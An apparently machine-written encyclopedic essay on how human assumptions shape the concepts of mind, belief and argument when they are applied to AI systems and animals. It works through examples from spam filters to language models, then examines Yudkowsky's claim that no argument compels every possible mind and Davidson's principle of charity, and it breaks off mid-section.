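# Human assumptions in the concepts of mind, belief and argument as applied to artificial agents

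## What does it mean for a concept of mind to carry human assumptions?

People formed the words "mind", "belief" and "argument" to describe one another, and now also apply them to animals, computer programs, imagined extraterrestrials and artificial agents that nobody has yet built. This is convenient and often harmless. But a word formed to describe humans may include human traits in its meaning, and a speaker who applies it to something else may assume those traits without noticing. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have worried about this since at least the 1890s.

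The worry becomes pressing when someone makes a claim about all minds or any two agents. For example, they might claim that some argument could be universally compelling, meaning that every mind in a stated class would accept it on encountering it, or that any two agents, however different, could come to understand each other. Both claims will probably seem plausible to someone who pictures a "mind" as a human being with odd opinions, but probably not to someone who pictures a process that steers a machine. Much of their disagreement may come from these pictures rather than from their arguments.

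### A spam filter that "believes"

An email program's spam filter is a good test case because hardly anyone would mistake it for a person. A simple filter counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that "lottery" appears in one spam message in 100 but in only one ordinary message in 10,000. A message containing "lottery" is then 100 times as likely to be spam as not, a probability of about 99 per cent. The filter multiplies this ratio by a similar one for every other word in the message, and moves the message to the junk folder if the result exceeds a threshold. The filter's owner might then say that it "believes" the message is spam.

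She may mean that the filter has worked out what the sender wants, perhaps her bank details. If so, she has credited it with a trait it lacks. The filter holds word counts and a threshold, and nothing in it represents senders or their plans. Anyone can correct this misattribution by looking at how the filter works.

The usual name for the habit is anthropomorphism. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define it as attributing human-like properties to non-human entities. For AI, they include any case in which someone treats a system as though it had human-like understanding, concern or autonomy, whether or not its design warrants this. An attribution could therefore be both anthropomorphic and correct, so calling it anthropomorphic doesn't show that it is wrong.

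Now suppose that the owner knows exactly how the filter works. She can still go wrong if a human trait is part of what she means by "belief". People can argue about their beliefs, and someone who is shown a good reason to give up a belief may do so. If the owner takes this to be part of what the word means, then once she grants that the filter "believes" something, she will assume that it can be persuaded. Her mother, whose messages keep vanishing, adds a line at the bottom: "this is really me, please don't block this". The filter only adds these eight words to its count. The owner had every fact about the filter right, and she expected it to be open to persuasion only because of the word "belief". This is an anthropomorphic presumption. She took a human trait to be part of the concept, so when she applied the concept to the filter, she attributed the trait to it without argument.

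There is a thinner way to use the word. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. His example is a chess program, whose next move is easier to foresee if one says that it "believes" a bishop is under threat than if one studies its circuits. As Freire and colleagues read him, taking the stance implies nothing about what the system really is. In that sense the spam filter does believe that the message is spam, and no harm follows. The harm comes when a speaker relies on the thin sense to justify the attribution and then draws conclusions that only a richer sense would support. (Some philosophers hold that nothing could have beliefs at all unless it were largely rational. They argue for that, so it is not a presumption in the present sense, though it may still be false.)

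The opposite error is anthropocentric bias. A neighbour insists that the spam filter cannot really tell spam from ordinary mail, because it does not read a message and grasp the point as she does. Yet it sorts most new messages correctly. She has confused the human way of doing the job with the job itself. Her judgment is biased because of the reason she gives, though a biased judgment can still be true by luck. Someone who denies that the filter has beliefs may well be right, but the fact that it works differently from a person is a poor reason for denying it.

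### The presumptions at issue

Seven presumptions bear on whether an argument could persuade every mind and whether any two agents could communicate. Persuasion here means changing what an agent believes or does by giving it reasons. Editing the filter's word table would change its verdicts, but it would not be persuasion because the filter would not have been given a reason.

| Presumption | What a speaker takes for granted | Bears on |
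|---|---|---|
| A single lasting subject | Whatever takes in the message is the same thing that later acts on it | Both |
| Responsiveness to reasons | A good reason, once understood, tends to change the agent | Persuasion |
| Shared rules of inference | The agent draws the conclusions that we would draw from the same premises | Both |
| Shared priors | Before the evidence arrives, the agent assigns roughly our probabilities | Persuasion |
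| Motives that accepted reasons can move | An agent that accepts a reason for acting has some motive that it engages | Persuasion |
| Communicative intentions | The agent produces signals in order to get something across | Communication |
| Concepts that match ours | The agent divides up the world much as we do | Both |

One word can cover all these traits because they mostly occur together in adult humans, but they may not occur together in other agents. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, made the same point about consciousness in a conversation on the website Edge. He said that its aspects tend to occur together in people, but that an artificial system might have some without the rest.

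The filter shows that two systems can share one of the seven, their rules of inference, while differing in another, their priors. Suppose two filters use the same word table and the same arithmetic, but one starts with a prior probability of spam of one half and the other with one in a thousand. Given only the word "lottery", the first calculates a 99 per cent probability of spam and the second about 9 per cent.

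For some rows, it is unclear how much the concept requires. Freire and colleagues, for example, report a dispute about communicative intentions. Carlos Montemayor denied that GPT-3, an early language model, had them, arguing that it had no communicative goals and could not take part in purposeful joint activity. Attah replies that a language model may have them in a weak sense, because it selects among many possible things to say. Neither is obviously wrong about GPT-3. They disagree about whether communication itself requires goals and joint activity or only human communication does, and more data about GPT-3 would not settle that.

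### From program names to the space of possible minds

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (a short notice that shares its title with McDermott's paper), summarizes the complaint as being that the programmer names a part after what she would like it to do, not what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, which is that the researcher should rename his main loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anybody, himself included, that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

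This is a good test for misattribution because it requires evidence for what the name had led people to assume. It is less useful against a presumption. If G0034 passes and everyone agrees that it implements some part of understanding, people go back to using the word "understanding", which still carries whatever else they mean by it.

Mitchell found the habit still common 45 years later. IBM claimed on its website that its Watson program understood "context and nuance in seven languages", and the head of DeepMind spoke of the "goal" of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Researchers also named tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such as "reading comprehension", so a high score on a narrow test led to headlines about machines that read better than people. Mitchell argues that even if specialists know such talk is only shorthand, it can mislead the public and unconsciously affect how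 the specialists themselves think.

In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawley (2019), a physicist by training, reports that he had written many programs that solve equations by successive approximation and had never thought of them as learning. Yet when he ran a small neural network that gradually learned to add binary numbers, he saw a tiny agent, although the two kinds of program are closely related mathematically. He rebuilt the network's arithmetic by hand in a spreadsheet, and two years later the code still gave him much the same sense of wonder. One man's report is thin evidence about specialists, but it suggests that knowing how a program works does not reliably prevent someone from seeing it as an agent.

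In his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman urged researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. The space of possible minds is the set of all systems that could count as minds, of which human minds are a small part. Sloman expected this space to range from thermostats through amoebae to people and machines, with many internal divisions and "not two but many extremes". He proposed to classify systems by what they can and cannot do, including internal feats such as recognising a face, and then to explain what gives each system its abilities.

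The size of the space of possible minds depends on how "mind" is defined. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates all minds with software and proves on that basis that there are infinitely many. A stricter definition would give a smaller space. A claim about "every mind" therefore has no definite content until the speaker says what counts as a mind. This matters a good deal for the claim that no argument persuades every mind.

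Sloman (2002) later argued in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* that the human content of mental words is hard to see because our ordinary concepts of mind rest on hidden assumptions about architecture, meaning what parts a system has and how they interact. He described three layers. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggers, deliberative mechanisms consider what would happen in hypothetical situations, and a "meta-management" layer monitors and partly redirects the other two. Some human emotions consist partly in the meta-management layer losing control of attention. If a creature lacks this layer, saying that it has lost control of its thoughts is neither true nor false, because it never had that control.

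Sloman also says that mental words are "cluster concepts", meaning that they refer to ill-defined bundles of capacities, no subset of which is clearly necessary or sufficient. People who argue over whether an insect is conscious may each have a different part of the bundle in mind, and since they disagree about what would count as evidence, experiments cannot settle the argument. He still expects a good theory of minds to extend and refine these words rather than discard them, much as chemists kept "iron" after they discovered isotopes. But he considers the comparison imperfect, because all matter has one architecture while minds have many. I think this is the important qualification, because it suggests that no single improved concept of belief will fit every possible believer.

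*Minds talk synopsis* (2026), from AISB, a British society for the study of AI, proposes to map the properties of mind without putting humans first. It warns that a narrower view risks both anthropomorphising AI and devaluing human thought as mere machinery.

### The same quarrel about animals

Psychologists were already working on this problem ninety years before Sloman's paper. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that an animal's action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Many readers took this as a ban on mental explanations wherever a behaviouristic one was available. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that they misread Morgan, who asked only for the least mentalistic interpretation that is also fair. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many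 philosophers would now restrict or drop the canon, but it can be useful where researchers already have good evidence that the species has the simpler capacity.

The canon guards against only one of two errors. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the other "anthropodenial", which Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, describes as refusing, before seeing the evidence, to attribute any human-like mental traits to animals. Smits thinks de Waal merely replaces one dogma with another. This criticism has some merit if de Waal's readers start to presume shared traits by default. But Andrews, in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, points out that if anthropomorphism means attributing uniquely human traits to animals, sceptics can't accuse anyone of it without knowing which traits are uniquely human, and finding that out often takes research.

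Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* identified a subtler mistake, which he called "anthropofabulation", in which researchers tie the standard for a capacity to an inflated idea of how well humans typically perform. An ape can then fail a test that many people would also fail. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he applied the same criticism to neural networks, arguing that critics scrutinise the machine's score closely but rarely ask how they chose and scored the human comparison.

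The parallel with animals is limited. Rats and people share ancestors and some needs, so, as Sloman notes, we can expect them to share many mechanisms. Computer programs don't share our ancestry. Language models resemble us in what they write, but they learned from human writing, which would produce some resemblance whatever their internal mechanisms.

### Judging language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which developers train to predict text. During training, the network assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write, the system picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers usually train the model further, on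 example conversations and by rewarding good answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. Many current models also write out a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The weights do not change in ordinary use, and the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. It is therefore unclear whether the single lasting subject would be the weights, one conversation, or the assistant character that appears in all of them.

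Such systems invite misattribution more than a spam filter does because, until recently, only people produced fluent and apt language. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They also relay a warning from Kambhampati and colleagues that "reasoning trace" is itself a wishful name and that "intermediate computations" would be safer. That is a fair criticism of the name, but changing it would not settle whether the text records or assists anything that deserves to be called reasoning.

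Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss the opposite error. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because they panic. They say that researchers who test language models look almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

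They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for taking every failure as proof that a capacity is missing, when something incidental, such as a student's panic, may have caused it. They describe three kinds of incidental cause.

- **Task demands.** Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also skipped the question and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results, so the models could track grammar better than they could answer questions about it.
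- **Computational bottlenecks.** One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated passes before it answers. In a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big, the model favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks" after more. The capacity was there, but the model had too little computation to use it.
- **Mechanistic interference.** Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It formed a general method for the sums, yet memorised answers went on spoiling its results on new ones until later training cleared them away.

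Their other main category is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a solution cannot be genuine if it differs from the human one. They say that a model can add if it uses a general procedure, even one that no person uses, but that a model with an enormous table of memorised sums cannot, because it would fail on a sum missing from the table. The test is how far the method generalises, not how closely it resembles human arithmetic.

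A sceptic may suspect that any failure can be explained away by calling its cause "auxiliary". A dispute over letter puzzles shows the danger. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they scrambled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models do badly. To decide such cases, Millière and Rathkopf propose that a cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that do not produce the system's successes. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires looking inside the network as well as at its scores.

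They also consider the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language, and so the only proper standard. They reply that human thought can guide the search for other examples without setting the conditions for success. If a definition of some competence includes facts about how brains implement it, then no silicon system could have that competence by definition, whatever experiments showed. Including a human trait in a definition can therefore cause two opposite errors. People who apply the concept freely will credit the machine with the trait, and those who notice that the trait is missing will deny the machine everything else the concept covers.

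Freire and colleagues find too little evidence to attribute a human-like mind to current systems, but they do not think this rules out a very different kind of mind. They note that the usual comparisons with human behaviour might be unreliable for detecting, understanding or communicating with such a mind.

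## Could any argument persuade every possible mind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claimed in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would hear it and not accept it. This conflicts with the feeling people tend to have, when they follow a proof, that anyone else who followed it would have to accept it too.

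He said this because some people hoped that any sufficiently advanced machine would work out the correct morality by itself, so nobody would need to program it in. But his claim covers arguments on every subject, including arithmetic.

### The count, the ghost and the little grey man

A day earlier, Yudkowsky (2008) had drawn a map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. An ellipse around the dot holds minds that might be far cleverer than ours but that we would still recognise as people. The next region out holds whatever those minds might grow into, and everything else lies beyond that, including artificial intelligences stranger than any of these. He warned readers not to generalise about all possible minds.

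He supported the warning with a count. Among minds whose complete design fits into a trillion bits (0s or 1s), there are roughly two to the power of a trillion possible designs, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all minds do X is false if even one of them doesn't, so it has that many chances to be false, while a claim that some mind does X has as many chances to be true. "Every mind would accept argument A" is a claim about all minds, so it seems very unlikely to be true.

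Yudkowsky thought that people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine. They think of programming a computer as giving orders to a servant, who might find the orders unreasonable and refuse them. If every mind contained such a servant, with good sense independent of the programming, a valid argument could persuade the servant to overrule the program. But a computer only runs its program, and nothing inside it decides whether to obey. A designer could write a program that reviews its own code and suggests changes, but it would do so by running code that somebody wrote.

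Someone who imagines a ghost in the machine is picturing a reasonable human inside it and asking whether that human would agree with the argument. This is anthropomorphic because it assumes that responding to reasons is part of what "mind" means.

A reader called Roko suggested that an AI could learn what humans think about right and wrong and then work out who was correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgment and where the code had come from. Roko answered that other code, influenced by data, might have written it in a way that no programmer could follow. That's a fair description of how a machine might learn, and it doesn't assume a mind separate from the code. But the machine's verdict would still depend on the code and data it started with, which was Yudkowsky's point.

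Yudkowsky also answered philosophers who hope to argue from no assumptions at all. They would need a listener who assumes nothing and can still follow an argument. He said that if one removes everything a mind uses to get from one thought to the next, what remains is a rock.

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that runs on electronic circuits and assents to an argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts at time T. Engineers could build a very similar mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At time T a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind does not assent. His appearance breaks no law of physics, since the engineers put him there. Someone who insists that the argument must still persuade this mind needs another character, a little blue woman who appears out of nowhere and strangles the grey man. Yudkowsky concluded that whether an argument compels assent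 depends on the mind that processes it.

### Why the device matters and the count does not

Yudkowsky's count of possible minds doesn't establish that no argument could persuade them all. A claim can have that many chances to be false and still be true. For example, multiplying any whole number by the next one up gives an even product, because one of the two numbers is always even. This holds for all two to the trillionth whole numbers that fit into a trillion bits, which is about as many as the minds in his count.

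The number of possible minds would be good evidence against universally compelling arguments if each mind accepted or rejected A independently. Even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting A, the number of dissenters would still have about 300 billion digits. But someone who believes in universally compelling arguments thinks that the verdicts are connected, and that all minds accept A because they are minds. The count will not persuade her unless she already doubts this. Yudkowsky wrote only that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion. In an earlier essay, he said that a mind could have almost any "logically consistent" property, but she would deny that a mind that rejects A is logically consistent.

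The device doesn't have this problem, and its logic can do without the little grey man:

- Let C be the class of systems that count as minds. An argument A is universally compelling for C if every system in C assents to A on meeting it.
- For any system s that assents to A, let s′ be a system that is identical to s except that it does not assent to A.
- Suppose that C has at least one member, and that whenever C contains a system s that assents to A, it also contains s′.
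- Pick any member of C. If it does not assent to A, then A is not universally compelling for C. If it does assent, then its altered copy is also in C and does not assent, so A is still not universally compelling for C.

The proof would work even if C had only two members, so it does not depend on the number of possible minds. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, reposted the essay for discussion with a short summary that leaves out this number. According to the summary, minds are physical processes, so one could in theory specify a mind that draws any conclusion in response to any argument.

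The answer therefore depends on whether C contains the altered copies. If C contains every possible program, it does, because a programmer can add an instruction to withhold assent whenever A comes up. The limit of a trillion bits makes little difference, since plenty of programs have room for one more instruction. If C is a narrower class, someone has to show that the altered copy still belongs to it.

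The device is unnecessary for the class of all programs, because that class includes a program that answers "no" to everything. But the device produces a dissenter that is as capable as the original in every other respect, so it would be much harder to dismiss as something without a mind, like a rock.

Even if no single argument persuades every mind, each mind might still accept some argument for the conclusion. The altered copy rejects A, but it might accept a different argument for the same conclusion. To prevent this, the programmer would have to stop the copy from accepting the conclusion, whatever the argument. She can do that too if she may choose from all programs, but the altered system is then less like the original.

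### Mathematics, science and objective truth

Five years later, Chris Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, described an exchange that had surprised him. A reader mostly agreed that no arguments are universally compelling but wished that some were. When Hallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky had meant to include mathematics and science, the reader was astonished, believing that "of course" those subjects have universally compelling arguments.

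Hallquist thought Yudkowsky's essay had too few examples, so he supplied some. He said that a possible mind might not recognise modus ponens, the rule that lets a reasoner who accepts "if P then Q" and "P" conclude "Q". Such a mind would be like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, who grants every premise and still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Other possible minds have priors that make them expect the future to differ from the past, or that prevent them from learning anything from observation.

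Hallquist conceded that such minds would probably not evolve, and would not survive for long if somebody programmed one. But he could easily imagine a mind that gets along well in general and is "irredeemably crazy" on particular questions. His example was a creationist who thinks the Earth is a few thousand years old and whom no evidence would move, however long he lived. Whether any human is actually like this is an empirical question, but Hallquist thought a possible mind certainly could be. His dissenter is more realistic than Yudkowsky's, because nobody has to build in a special mechanism for rejecting the argument.

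The age of the Earth would be an objective fact even if this creationist existed, because the Earth was billions of years old before there was anybody to convince. Hallquist argued that if unpersuadable minds do not threaten objective truth about the Earth, they do not threaten it about right and wrong either. He had seen someone cite the lack of universally compelling arguments as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and he thought this was a mistake. Yudkowsky had reached a similar position in 2008, writing that wherever validity or objectivity comes from, it cannot depend on an argument that would convince every physically possible mind.

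They are right about this, but their reasoning only removes an objection. For any claim, true or false, some possible mind would reject it, so we can't infer from a dissenter's existence whether the claim is true. A person who hoped to prove that her moral standards were objective by finding an argument that nobody could resist will need a different proof. Hallquist later wondered whether some readers were really troubled by the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. That would be a separate worry, because a mind could accept every argument about the facts and still not share our goals.

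### Is the altered system still a mind?

Several readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008 thought he used the word "mind" too broadly. One was puzzled that he had bothered to make the argument, since everyone meets irrational people and no one had claimed that an argument would convince every mind. This reader thought the view worth discussing was that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Another reader replied that few people make the universal claim outright, but that most present their arguments as though they believed it. That may be true of how people argue, but it doesn't address the claim about rational minds.

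Some philosophers don't expect arguments to produce universal agreement even among philosophers. Ballantyne (2014), writing about knockdown arguments, quotes David Lewis's view that nobody can defeat disagreeing philosophers "by sheer force of argument". He also quotes Robert Nozick, who imagined an argument so powerful that anyone who refused its conclusion would die. Everyone left alive would agree, but they might not have been persuaded. Peter van Inwagen, whom Ballantyne quotes too, says that no philosophical argument strikes all qualified philosophers as compelling. This claim depends on who counts as qualified, because a philosopher could make it false by counting only people who accept a particular argument.

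Yudkowsky allowed that some series of arguments might compel every neurologically intact human. He thought compelling every possible mind would be a very different matter, and he was right, because humans share a brain design.

Another commenter, apparently Mike Vassar, attacked the device directly. He imagined a complete computer copy of himself connected to a small voice-recognition system. Whenever this system detects the question "Is the sky blue?", it resets the copy to the state it was once in after hearing "Is the sky green?" The copy presumably answers "no", so the combined system answers "no" when asked whether the sky is blue. The commenter would call only the copy a mind, and would consider the voice-recognition system external to it.

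The strength of this reply depends on where the device intervenes. Imagine a machine that checks mathematical proofs. It stores the theorems it accepts, uses them in later work, and lights a green lamp to show that it has accepted one. Someone gives it Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number.

If a technician disconnected the lamp that signals assent, the machine would still store the theorem and use it the next day, so its belief would not have changed. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's transistor unless the rest of the mind depends on what the transistor does. If it does not, the little grey man who switches the transistor changes only what the mind reports, not what it believes.

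She could instead make the machine delete the theorem whenever it is about to store it. The machine will then never rely on the theorem, and it may waste hours looking for the largest prime. It accepts every line of Euclid's proof except the last. Calling the deletion routine external is less convincing now that the routine affects everything the machine does with prime numbers.

Or she could alter the machine's rules for checking proofs so that Euclid's reasoning fails at some step. This would add no separate device that anyone could call external. But the machine would probably reject many other proofs as well, so its response to Euclid would no longer be its only difference from the original. A change is harder to keep small when it is closer to the machine's own reasoning.

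This is a problem for Yudkowsky's picture, but it does not refute it. To show that A is not universally compelling, he needs only one mind that rejects it, and that mind need not be nearly identical to one that accepts it. Hallquist's creationist might be an example, since his refusal could be part of how he thinks about geology in general. The commenter's reply works against dissent that someone has added to a mind from outside, but a mind may also dissent because of how it reasons.

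Phil Goetz, who agreed with Vassar, gave the broadest version of the complaint. He said Yudkowsky was using "mind" to mean something like "computable function", which is anything a program could calculate. Goetz wanted to reserve the word for a program that controls an agent and helps it accomplish goals in the real world. Such programs face many restrictions from the real world, more if the agent has to look after itself, and still more if many such agents evolve together or compete for resources. Goetz thought that, with all these restrictions, sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than human minds do.

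Yudkowsky had expected some resistance of this kind, and complained that people could always say that anything which does not do things their way is "by definition" not a mind. But he had not defined the word himself. One commenter objected that he had told readers only that minds are optimisation processes (processes that steer towards some results rather than others), that a human brain is a mind, and that evolution is not. Yudkowsky also suggested that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, might be an extremely powerful optimiser that we would not recognise as a mind. So he too was willing to exclude some capable systems, but he gave no rule for doing so. Without one, nobody can tell whether the altered copies count as minds.

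### "Sufficiently sane" minds

A commenter on Hallquist's post pointed out that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. Some meant an argument that would convince even a rock or a mind without modus ponens, and they were right that no such argument exists. Others meant an argument that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter expected all such minds to eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, or whatever theories improve on them.

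Said Achmiz called this a dodge. If "sufficiently sane" just means that a mind uses modus ponens, learns from experience and so on, then we have defined sanity by the features that lead minds to accept our arguments, and it is no discovery that sane minds accept them. He pointed out that one could defend any claim this way. If a mind does not agree that ice cream is delicious, one can say that it lacks the property it would need to agree, and that without this property it is hardly a mind at all.

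Tyrrell McAllister answered by defining a sufficiently sane mind as one with a sufficient tendency to form true conclusions from a sufficiently wide variety of evidence. This definition mentions no rule of inference. We expect sane minds to use modus ponens because we believe it leads to true conclusions. If there could be a world in which modus ponens failed, a sane inhabitant of that world would not use it.

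I think this answers the charge of circularity, because McAllister's definition doesn't settle whether all sane minds accept a given argument. But the answer may well be "no", since the definition requires only a general tendency to reach true conclusions, which allows exceptions. If a sane mind were altered so that it never accepted Euclid's theorem, it would still draw true conclusions about the weather, the stock market and almost all of mathematics, so it would still be sufficiently sane. The class of sane minds therefore contains both the original and the altered copy, and the proof from 2008 applies to that class.

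We could raise the standard for sanity until a single failure disqualified a mind. Every sane mind would then accept every good argument, but only by definition, and Achmiz could repeat his complaint. It is better to claim only that saner minds tend to accept more good arguments, and that a mind that rejects one has made an error in its reasoning. That might satisfy many people who believe in the power of proof.

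Someone in the thread then asked whether a paperclip maximiser (an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips) is insufficiently sane if it fails to form true conclusions about morality. Another commenter replied that the machine knows what is moral and does not care. On that view, its indifference gives no reason to doubt its sanity, because it accepts the moral conclusions even though they don't motivate it.

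### Minds that have to function

Under the same post, a commenter called dspeyer proposed a different restriction, which was to count only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. Roughly, a mind functions if it tends to get what it desires more often than it would if it did not desire it. This excludes a mind that does not want to die, knows that drinking some poison will kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison. Such a mind would drink it, die, and no longer be a mind. Among the minds that remain, dspeyer expected universally compelling arguments to exist, at least in mathematics and perhaps elsewhere.

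This proposal is appealing because the environment excludes the dissenting minds, so nobody can accuse dspeyer of defining them away because they dissent. But Kaj Sotala objected that a mind may do better by refusing to listen to certain arguments. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something when his job depends on his not understanding it. Many people already benefit from ignoring true but unpopular claims. Another commenter doubted that any mind could ignore something as basic as modus ponens and still work. A third replied that a mind might reject it in some situations and not in others.

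An error harms an agent only if it deprives the agent of something it wants. A mistake about poison can be fatal, but the proof-checking machine that never accepts Euclid's theorem loses some time, or nothing if nobody asks it about prime numbers. Hallquist's creationist could run a successful shop. So requiring a mind to function may exclude minds that reason badly about everything, but for almost any particular argument, some functioning mind will reject it and prosper. If any arguments are universally compelling for functioning minds, they are probably simple inferences that every agent needs all the time, and even then an agent might make exceptions where they do no harm.

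The restriction also admits too much. If we say that a thermostat desires a warm room, it passes dspeyer's test of getting what it desires, because it gets a warm room more often than it would if nobody had set it to produce one. Yet no argument will persuade a thermostat of anything. One could exclude the thermostat because a living room is not a moderately complex environment, but a flu virus has to cope with the human immune system. Another commenter, who suggested that a mind is sufficiently sane if it is effective enough to threaten his values, accepted that a flu virus would qualify. Someone's reply to him implied that a flu virus cannot be taught mathematics.

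A system must therefore be able to take in an argument as well as be effective. This seems to require that it has beliefs and can change them for reasons. Whether any argument would then persuade every such system depends on how rational a system must be to have beliefs at all.

### What is possible and what people are likely to build

The 2008 proof shows that dissenting minds are possible, but not how likely they are, so it does not follow that the next intelligent machine will be impossible to persuade. The count does not give a probability either, because nobody builds a machine by choosing a trillion bits at random. Almost all such strings would do nothing of interest if run.

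In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that even if the space of possible minds is as varied as Yudkowsky said, programmers will give an AI the assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, so it will tend to reach conclusions they find acceptable. A commenter called TheAncientGeek took this further under Hallquist's post, saying that people who expect to be able to reason with an AI assume it will come from a realistic research project whose members are competent and mean well. By this reasoning, a successful project would produce a machine that is intelligent, therefore rational, and therefore open to persuasion.

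Other commenters attacked two steps in this argument. One said that researchers might try to build a persuadable machine and fail, since nobody knows exactly how to do it. TheAncientGeek replied that the failed machine would merely be irrational, and about as dangerous as David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist. This seems too optimistic, because a machine might be unreasonable about one subject and very competent at everything else. Another commenter said that TheAncientGeek was using "rational" in two senses, since a machine may be effective at reaching its goals without listening to what people tell it.

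TheAncientGeek was right that the builders' aims and methods matter more than the size of the space of possible minds. But builders don't always want a machine that they can persuade. A bank would not want its vault program to open the door at three in the morning for anyone with a good enough argument. Its engineers could deliberately build the equivalent of the little grey man by giving the program a rule about opening hours that no conversation can affect.

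It is also unclear how varied AIs are likely to be. Yudkowsky suggested that a person may have more in common with a petunia than two AI designs have with each other, since people and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this was a bad argument. Every English document contains the word "the", he said, so by the same reasoning two works of literature from different countries might be less similar than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. One shared part doesn't show how similar two wholes are, and it is even weaker evidence about the machines that people will actually build. Language models, for example, learned from human writing, much of which consists of people giving each other reasons. This could make them more open to argument than a typical design on Yudkowsky's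 map of possible minds.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that an argument alone is not enough to persuade a machine. A builder who relies on a machine accepting a particular argument therefore needs some reason to think that the machine's design or training will lead it to do so.

The table gives the answer for four readings of "mind", from the widest to the narrowest.

| What "mind" means | Is some argument universally compelling for this class? | Reason |
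|---|---|---|
| Any computable function | False | The class contains a program that assents to nothing, as well as an altered copy of every program that assents. |
| A goal-directed controller | False | Some controllers cannot take in arguments. Among those that can, the question is open only for a few basic inferences that an agent could not survive without. |
| A believer | Open | It depends on how rational a system must be to have beliefs. If accepting a certain inference is part of having beliefs, universality is true by definition for that inference. |
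| A human-like person | Open | This is a question for psychology, unless "human-like" already includes accepting the argument, in which case universality is true by definition. |

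## Does having beliefs require human-like rationality?

Whether some argument could persuade every believer depends on how irrational a believer can be. In the 1970s the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing could be irrational most of the time and still have beliefs. If he was right, anything with beliefs accepts many good arguments. But it could still reject any particular one, so his view doesn't guarantee that there is an argument every believer would accept.

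### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked how anyone could work out what a speaker means and believes without already knowing the speaker's language, a task he called radical interpretation. In his example, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet", and an interpreter who knows no German may be able to tell that he thinks this sentence is true. But Kurt thinks it is true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. If he says it in a downpour, he may mean that it is raining and be right, or he may mean that it is snowing and be badly mistaken. If she can credit him with any beliefs she likes, she can make the sentence mean anything.

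Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter must assume that Kurt is mostly right, by her own standards, about obvious things such as rain, and that his beliefs mostly fit together. She can then match his sentences to the circumstances in which he accepts them. Once she understands enough of his sentences, she can start to find his mistakes.

Davidson argued that an interpretation that makes Kurt mostly irrational leaves the interpreter without evidence for it. He did not mean that she should be kind, or that most speakers happen to be sensible. Suppose she translates Kurt as saying that his cat is asleep, but also that cats are made of glass, fall from clouds and dissolve in milk. She should conclude that his word doesn't mean "cat", because he can be wrong about cats only if he is right about enough for his thoughts to be about cats. Similarly, if he regularly accepted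 a sentence she translated as "it is cold and raining" but denied the one she translated as "it is raining", she would have no grounds for translating the connecting word as "and".

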